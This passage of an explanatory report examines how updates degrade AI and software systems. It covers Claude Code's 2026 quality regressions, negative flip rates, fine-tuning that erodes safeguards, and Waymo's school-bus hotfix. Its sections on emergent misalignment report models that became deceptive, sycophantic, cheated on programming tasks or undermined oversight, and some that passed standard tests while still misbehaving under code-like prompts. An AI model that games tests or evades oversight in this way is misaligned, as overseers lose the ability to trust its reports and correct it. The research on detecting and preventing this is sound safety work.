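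Cherny pointed out that a message in the program had announced the change and let users opt out. One user replied that they had learned of it only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that repairing the damage had taken perhaps a day of work. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it more visible, though they may have been satisfied with it or simply ignored the notices. The company reversed the change on 7 April, and later gave its new Opus 4.7 model an even higher default.

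### A bug that kept erasing the model's reasoning

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that it can later see why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the text, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case, described by Cherny, in which the system could have to reprocess 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) when a user returned, using up much of that user's allowance.

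On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, the setting stayed on, so every later request in that session kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task could disappear.

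The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and use tools oddly. The change was meant to save computing work, but each deletion altered the text of the conversation, so the cache no longer matched it and more computing was needed. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

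The bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. One reason is that few tests leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic called such idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Two unrelated changes made the bug even harder to reproduce. Anthropic was running an internal experiment with how messages queued on its servers, so its staff were using a slightly different system from customers. A change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

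Code reviewers faced a different difficulty, because the fault lay in how several programs worked together. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but missed it with the older Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it is a single known bug, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Anthropic now plans to give the reviewer access to more of the related code.

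### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to at most 25 words, and final answers to at most 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the chosen evaluations. Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a wider set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

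A drop this small is hard to detect. If the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, engineers would need to run about 3,800 tasks with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If they ran both prompts on the same tasks, and the new line caused failures on 6% of the tasks and fixed 3%, about 780 tasks would be enough. More tasks of the wrong kind would not have helped, because a limit on explanation may do considerable harm on long problems without affecting short ones.

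Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If a prompt line has no effect and engineers run 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so. The 3% result is more convincing because it appeared with both models.

Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either may change nothing, because the other still keeps the answers short. Anthropic said that the length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", so engineers also need to test some lines together. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who said that other instructions to be brief remained after 20 April. Anthropic had announced only that it was removing the new limit, so both accounts could be correct.

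### How the changes hid one another

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower reasoning effort | Memory bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

In late March, a user who noticed worse results might have raised the effort setting and found that the assistant still lost track of earlier work. A user who never left a session idle would not have seen the memory problem. Anthropic restored the higher default effort setting on 7 April, but the memory bug remained for three more days, so the first fix could have seemed to fail. The length limit then took effect on the same day a new model was released, so users could reasonably blame the model.

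Anthropic began investigating in early March, when only the effort setting had changed. It struggled to distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in their opinions, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Together, the complaints looked like a general decline with no single cause.

Random assignment would have made the causes easier to separate. If Anthropic had given each change to a randomly chosen tenth of users, independently of the other changes, users with and without the memory bug would have had the same mix of effort settings. A difference in results between those two groups would have pointed to the bug. Anthropic would have needed a useful measure of quality, but its engineers could have kept making other changes.

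Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less intelligent, with a wider set of tests and a waiting period for problems to appear. It will run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, keep measuring the effect of each line, and make prompt changes easier to review. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

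### The complaints and Anthropic's reply

Many users were as angry about Anthropic's response as about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, pointing to its full technical report. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

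Some users had measured the decline themselves. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude was reasoning less and had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic's report confirms some of these symptoms but not every claim. Cherny explained that Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning by default since February, so a stored session could contain no visible reasoning even when the model had reasoned at length.

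Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, a difference too small to be good evidence of a decline.

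Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to reduce the load. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said it never intentionally degrades its models. The suspicion was reasonable, because all three changes were at least partly meant to reduce the amount of text Claude processed or produced. However, this does not show that Anthropic meant to lower quality, and the memory bug clearly worked against saving computing power. The lower effort setting is the most awkward case for Anthropic, because the company knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers in return for speed and lower usage.

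One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results and then changed the system prompt without telling users.

### The same weights on different servers

Complaints about Claude getting worse are older than Claude Code. In April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton responded to such complaints by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that the company could not see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may have been correct at the time, but in the summer of 2025 Anthropic's serving software made some Claude models give worse answers even though their weights had not changed.

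One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it affected about 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company shared work among servers sharply raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their later messages were likely to go there too, so some users got repeated bad answers while others got none.

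A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how the software picks each next token from the most likely candidates. A hidden compiler fault sometimes made Anthropic's fast approximate method discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking this fault. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and this update caused negative flips.

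Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs, and promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the servers that customers use. Such tests may have helped Anthropic rule out the API quickly in 2026, but they could not be expected to find a fault in Claude Code's handling of old sessions.

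### Loud and quiet failures

Grok's faults lasted hours, while Claude Code's memory bug lasted 15 days and the Sonnet 4 routing fault about a month. Grok's faults were easier to notice. A post praising Hitler is obviously wrong, and anyone on X can see and share it, whereas a coding assistant works mostly in private and sometimes makes mistakes even when nothing is broken. Company size and engineering skill cannot explain much of the difference.

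An individual programmer has little chance of proving a moderate decline. If bad sessions rose from 20% to 25%, a programmer would need records of about 1,100 sessions from before the change and 1,100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten sessions a day, collecting both sets would take more than seven months. A company with many thousands of users could collect that many sessions quickly, but it would need a reliable way to recognise a bad one.

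An automatic filter can stop some obvious failures before anyone sees them. xAI said on 8 July that it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. Doing so the night before might have prevented much of the harm.

An obvious failure may be detected sooner, but it is not necessarily less harmful. Some of Grok's antisemitic posts remained accessible after xAI had begun deleting them. Subtle failures can also cause damage that remains after the fix. Restoring Claude Code's settings did not repair the code it had already written. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noted that a person working with the assistant can correct it, but in an automated process the mistake may not show until several tasks later.

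Users can sometimes identify a quiet fault if they can still install the old version. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer describes large tasks being cut off after an update to a coding tool. The same tasks finished when the programmer went back to the previous version. Reinstalling the update brought the problem back, and removing it again fixed it. This is one person's report, but switching back and forth is much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because an unrelated change would have had to come and go at the same moments.

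## Experiments on whether test results survive an update

The programmer who kept switching between two versions of a coding tool was running a small experiment in which only the version changed. Researchers have run more systematic experiments, in which they take a system with known test results, change it in a controlled way and test it again. The experiments from before 2025 used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are out of date, but researchers still use many of their methods and definitions.

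### A more accurate adviser and a worse result

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paid online workers to play a game with an AI adviser called Marvin. The workers decided whether each box in a series was defective, and Marvin recommended an answer. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead choose an option that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

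Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would break even. To make money, workers had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task without help.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, meaning that it added no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. This update improved results. For other workers, Marvin began to fail on boxes that it used to get right, and they did worse than if it had stayed at 80% because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

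The payments help explain this. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents a box before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the extra accuracy was worth little. But suppose all the new errors fell on boxes where the worker had learned to trust Marvin, and the worker kept trusting it there. Out of 100 boxes, the worker would accept 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and would average only 0.2 cents a box.

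A smaller penalty for mistakes would have reduced the loss. But the game told workers immediately whether they had been right. A doctor who relies on an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital may wait weeks to find out, and so would take much longer to notice that the system's weaknesses had changed.

Bansal and colleagues also trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All the models became more accurate, but the new versions were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. These figures probably exaggerate what happens when a company updates a mature product, because a model trained on 200 examples is a poor starting point.

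### Counting new errors

The usual measure of this problem comes from Amazon researchers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
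|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 60 cases and breaks 40, so the negative flip rate is 4%. Half of the new version's errors are new to users. Engineers can't calculate the negative flip rate from the two accuracy figures, which are consistent with any rate from 0 to 8%. They have to keep the old version's answer to each case and compare it with the new version's.

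Even retraining the same model produces flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of the images without improving accuracy.

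To reduce flips, the researchers trained a new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra emphasis on images the old one had classified correctly. In one comparison, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

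Researchers have since applied the idea more widely. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts "robustness negative flips", which are inputs on which an updated model loses resistance to attack. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) presents a method for declining questions that cannot be answered from an image. The method leaves the answering model unchanged and sets the threshold for declining to limit the loss of correct answers. This is a good way to design a small update, because the only new fault it can introduce on an answerable question is an unnecessary refusal.

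### Compatible updates for language models

Many companies adapt a general language model to their own task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They often train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. When the general model changes, they have to train the adapter again.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured what happens to individual answers when they do. They used Meta's Llama models and Microsoft's Phi models, and tested them on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column below divides the negative flip rate by the old accuracy:

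| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flip rate | Earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |

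In the first row, the score barely changed, but about a fifth of the answers did, because the update fixed slightly more than 10% of cases while breaking others. Echterhoff and colleagues found that flips were most common when the overall gain was small, partly because a weak old model has few correct answers to lose. In mathematics, Llama 2 was clearly better overall but failed on about a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved.

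The remedy starts from the new adapter and trains it further, pulling it towards the new model's predictions wherever it predicts the next token correctly and towards the old model's wherever it is wrong. For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Compatibility and accuracy may have improved together because the method combined useful knowledge from both models.

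The method worked much less well when the old model was poor. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the method barely reduced flips in mathematics and lowered accuracy from 30% to 27%. It also requires another training run with both models available, so it suits a scheduled update better than a hotfix.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known study of a deployed product, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to reason step by step about whether each one was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

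The result reflected a change in GPT-4's behaviour, although it looked like a large loss of mathematical ability. The June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime), so it was right on 99.8% of the composite numbers but only 2.4% of the primes. Its score therefore depended on the proportion of primes in the test.

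The March version's score had also depended on written reasoning. Without the instruction to think step by step, it scored 59.6%, and the June version scored 51.0%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from the June version not following the instruction. A different prompt might have recovered the ability, but the study did not establish this.

The objection matters less to people whose software relied on the old behaviour, because a program that needed reasoned answers from GPT-4 would have stopped working properly whether or not the objection is correct. The study is good evidence that a prompt tested on one version can fail on the next, but weak evidence about what the next version could do.

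Such large changes were probably unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) describes daily and monthly tests of ChatGPT on 21 benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts were below 5%. But an average can stay steady while many answers change, as the Llama figures show.

### Harmless fine-tuning and weaker safeguards

Fine-tuning a model for a task such as customer service may change what it refuses to do, even if the company doesn't intend that. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on Alpaca, a common collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them with 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that drew the most harmful kind of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model.

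Later experiments confirm that this can happen but make the size of the effect much less certain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, saved 150 versions, and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply with many more of these requests in every case, but repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed the result. In the most extreme example, two runs that differed only in their seed produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

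A developer who trains and tests a model only once could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a new dataset or safeguard. Testing the same version more thoroughly would not help, because the variation also comes from training. A company that retrains a model with the same data and settings therefore still needs to test the version it releases.

Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions. This weakened its safeguards much less than training on new material did, so the new material seems to be the main cause, rather than the training process itself.

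Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a more varied pattern. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four training settings, and tested them with 1,840 safety questions. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and then less common. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average. The two largest, with 8 billion weights each, were about as safe as before, and the fourth had improved.

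The same experiment revealed a problem with the test. Two of the datasets taught models to answer with a single letter or word, and some models then answered safety questions that way too. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so models that had lost the ability to answer sensibly appeared to have become dangerous. Switching judges could also change the conclusion about the same update. So when a safety score changes after an update, engineers need to read some of the answers before deciding what went wrong.

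### Narrow training and broadly bad conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment.

How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of about 20% came from eight questions chosen because they drew interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still remarkable for a model trained only on code.

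OpenAI researchers then looked for a cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice on subjects including health, law and car repair. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature themselves.

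*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The matching documents were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen characters that the model had already learned from its original training data, which would explain how fine-tuning on code can affect answers on other subjects.

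The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November study of eight models and 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size, but chance differences between training runs could have hidden one because the study trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Deception increased especially consistently, and all the models became less coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

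### Repairs that pass the standard test

Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of bad answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. A repair this small would be attractive as a hotfix, but some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level even after more training.

*An Emergent Mirage* also found that misalignment disappeared after only a few good examples, but traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

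More seriously, the repair may work only on the questions in the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like code.

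Regression tests should therefore include the conditions in which the fault arose as well as the questions that first revealed it. If a model learned something bad from programming examples, some tests should look like programming work even when they ask about something else.

Preventing the fault during training may be better than correcting it later. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so developers could stop training early. In the seven training runs with clear misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last point that passed the safety test, though two runs had reached only 75% and 87%. Passing meant only that the test found no statistically significant decline. One model whose training was stopped early did about as badly as the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke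 bad behaviour.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several other methods. Mixing selected safety examples into the training data worked best overall and preserved the model's coherence and ability to learn new tasks. This is encouraging because the method's overhead is low enough for routine updates.

### Can a few tests stand in for the full set?

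A team with an hour to release a hotfix may be able to run only some of its tests, and which cases it runs matters as much as how many. The cases the hotfix is meant to correct, which are the most tempting to run, cannot reveal negative flips (cases the old version passed and the new one fails), because the old version failed all of them.

In the earlier example with a negative flip rate of 4%, a random sample of 200 cases would contain about eight flips. If engineers found exactly eight, they could put the true rate between about 1.7% and 7.7% with 95% confidence. A sample of this size is enough to show that the update breaks some cases that used to work, but eight flips are unlikely to include every kind of case it breaks.

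Choosing sensitive questions makes the test faster. At the 20% rate of bad answers on Betley's eight selected questions, 14 independent answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. At the 6% rate on the 48 questions, it would take 49 answers. However, the selected questions exaggerate how common the fault is and can completely miss a different one. Dubiński and colleagues used the same eight questions as their standard test, and it missed the misbehaviour that depended on the form of the prompt.

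A sample also needs to cover each kind of risk. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards more in some risk categories than in others, and the pattern was similar in both models they tested. A quick test drawn from one or two categories could therefore miss most of the damage.

Measuring a model's internal activity may help engineers decide what to retest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning could predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. Engineers might use such predictions to run the riskiest questions first. Wang and colleagues could separate their aligned and misaligned models by measuring internal features on a single prompt. In another test, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training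 data was bad, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

These shortcuts are promising, but the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for. Neither experiment chose a small set of tests in advance, applied it to a series of new updates and checked the results against the full set. Until someone does, it is safer to use a small set to stop a release than to approve one. A team could run the small set before a staged hotfix and the full set while only a few users have the new version.

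### Prompt edits, compression and new models

A prompt edit doesn't change the weights, but its effect on safety depends heavily on the model. Qi and colleagues tested the original GPT-3.5 Turbo with two system prompts, and the rate of the most harmful answers was 5.5% with one and 4.5% with the other, a difference of about three answers in 330. In the experiment with insecure code, a system prompt raised the rate of bad answers from below 0.4% to 25%. An ordinary edit will usually have an effect closer to the first result than the second, but engineers cannot tell from the prompt alone. For example, Claude Code's 25-word limit looked harmless until Anthropic ran a wider set of tests.

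Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model costs less to run. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models compressed to 2 bits per weight are more vulnerable than those compressed to 4 or 8. Mild compression therefore seems less risky than severe, but this does not show that a safety score from the uncompressed model still applies after mild compression.

Fine-tuning is a small change by most measures, and may add less than 1% to the number of weights, but it can have a large effect on safety. Other test scores are a poor guide to whether safety has changed. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a model kept its original score on a truthfulness test but misbehaved on questions related to its bad training data. Developers therefore need to repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning, even if the model's general abilities seem unchanged.

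When a company replaces the whole model, by contrast, overall accuracy may stay the same or improve, so the old average can be a reasonable first guess for a closely related successor. But the old results are a much weaker guide to which individual cases the new model will get right. A company that depends on particular cases, such as a set of standard contracts or common medical questions, needs to test the new model on them.

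### How closely the experiments resemble real updates

The experiments on emergent misalignment used far more bad data than a careful company would. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, visible misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. Training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. A major developer also trains its models for much longer, on a far wider range of material, and includes safety examples.

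But real updates can involve similar mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers on a narrow subject, it also became broadly misaligned. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, had a milder version of the same problem. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on real programming tasks learned to cheat on them. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

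The work on harmless fine-tuning is closer to everyday practice. Many businesses adapt small open models with the same kinds of adapter and similar amounts of data, and few have a safety team to check the result. Their data is the main difference from the experiments, because a company's support messages or legal documents may affect a model differently from a public collection of instructions.

When the supplier releases a new general model, these businesses also have to switch to it and retrain their adapter at the same time. The experiments mostly study these two changes separately. Echterhoff and colleagues measured how the combination affects correct answers, but not how it affects safeguards. A business could separate the effects of the two changes by running its safety tests on the new model alone and then again with the adapter.

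## Waymo: correcting driving software while the cars kept running

An update can break a feature that nobody has edited. In August 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, changed how its cars predict what other road users will do next. Some of the cars then began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo kept its taxis running while it wrote a hotfix, but cars kept passing stopped buses even after the whole fleet had the new software.

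### A car that tried to get out of the way

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers have to wait, because a child may cross the road. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature went wrong after the software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software sometimes identified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

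In the first case that Waymo later linked to this fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car pulled out of a side street, stopped, then drove round the front of a bus and along its far side, close to children getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October because of media coverage of the Atlanta incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier incidents as high.

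Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix instead of waiting for the next scheduled version. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It also changes how the cars behave around buses in other ways.

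Rolling back the software might have been quicker. In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta software to a limited group of drivers, and some cars gave false collision warnings and braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the release within about a day and restored the previous version. But drivers notice sudden braking immediately, whereas a Waymo car that passes a school bus may have nobody in it to notice the mistake.

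Tesla also had a recent version to return to, whereas Waymo's earlier version was more than two months old by late October 2025 and may have had problems with buses too. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August release cannot have caused any that came before it. In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 violations by mid-November, but Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault it had corrected. At least seven of Austin's violations must therefore have had another cause, unless Waymo failed to attribute some to that fault.

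### Violations after the hotfix

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured the Austin district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent on 20 November, reports five violations after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

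These five violations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 incidents ran from 19 August to 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the hotfix until 17 November. Still, after Waymo's letter, the district had little reason to expect the same fault to continue for almost two more weeks.

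The later violations are harder to excuse. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on 1 December. Early that month the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed the test. Four hours is too short to catch an occasional fault, and a car park has little of the traffic that the cars had been misjudging.

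By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, five of them in the roughly eight weeks since Waymo had finished the update. At the autumn rate there would have been about 13 in that time, or about eight if schools were closed for about three of those weeks. If eight were expected, chance alone would produce five or fewer about 19% of the time. Waymo had announced in December that the updates "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The Austin figures are consistent with an improvement but too small to establish one.

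The hotfix could not have removed the cause of at least one of the five. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

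In this case the driving software acted correctly, but a remote assistant overrode it. Even perfect pre-release tests of the hotfix could have missed this problem unless they included the remote staff and what those staff could see on their screens. One remedy would be to keep the car stopped whenever its cameras detect a stop arm, until a second assistant agrees that it can move.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety engineer Phil Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 or early 2028.

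In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the hotfix had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The hotfix did not end the problem, but this does not mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix replaced it, while the period since then is much longer and the fleet has grown. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and schools were closed for the summer.

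### A recall with nothing to bring back

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer tells owners about a safety defect and they take their cars to a dealer for repair. Waymo had no owners to notify because it owns all its cars, and it updates them remotely. Its safety board decided on 2 December 2025 to issue a recall, and the company filed the report on 10 December, 23 days after the hotfix had reached the last of the 3,067 cars. The recall did not change any car, but it put the defect, its history and the remedy on the public record and brought legal duties.

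Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval before installing the hotfix. A week after Waymo had finished installing it, Tanya Topka, who runs the regulator's defects office, was still asking the company whether a fix existed and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November). Installing a fix without waiting for approval makes sense when a fault is urgent, because Waymo did not have to leave the fault in place while officials read test results. But it also meant that only Waymo judged whether the hotfix was ready.

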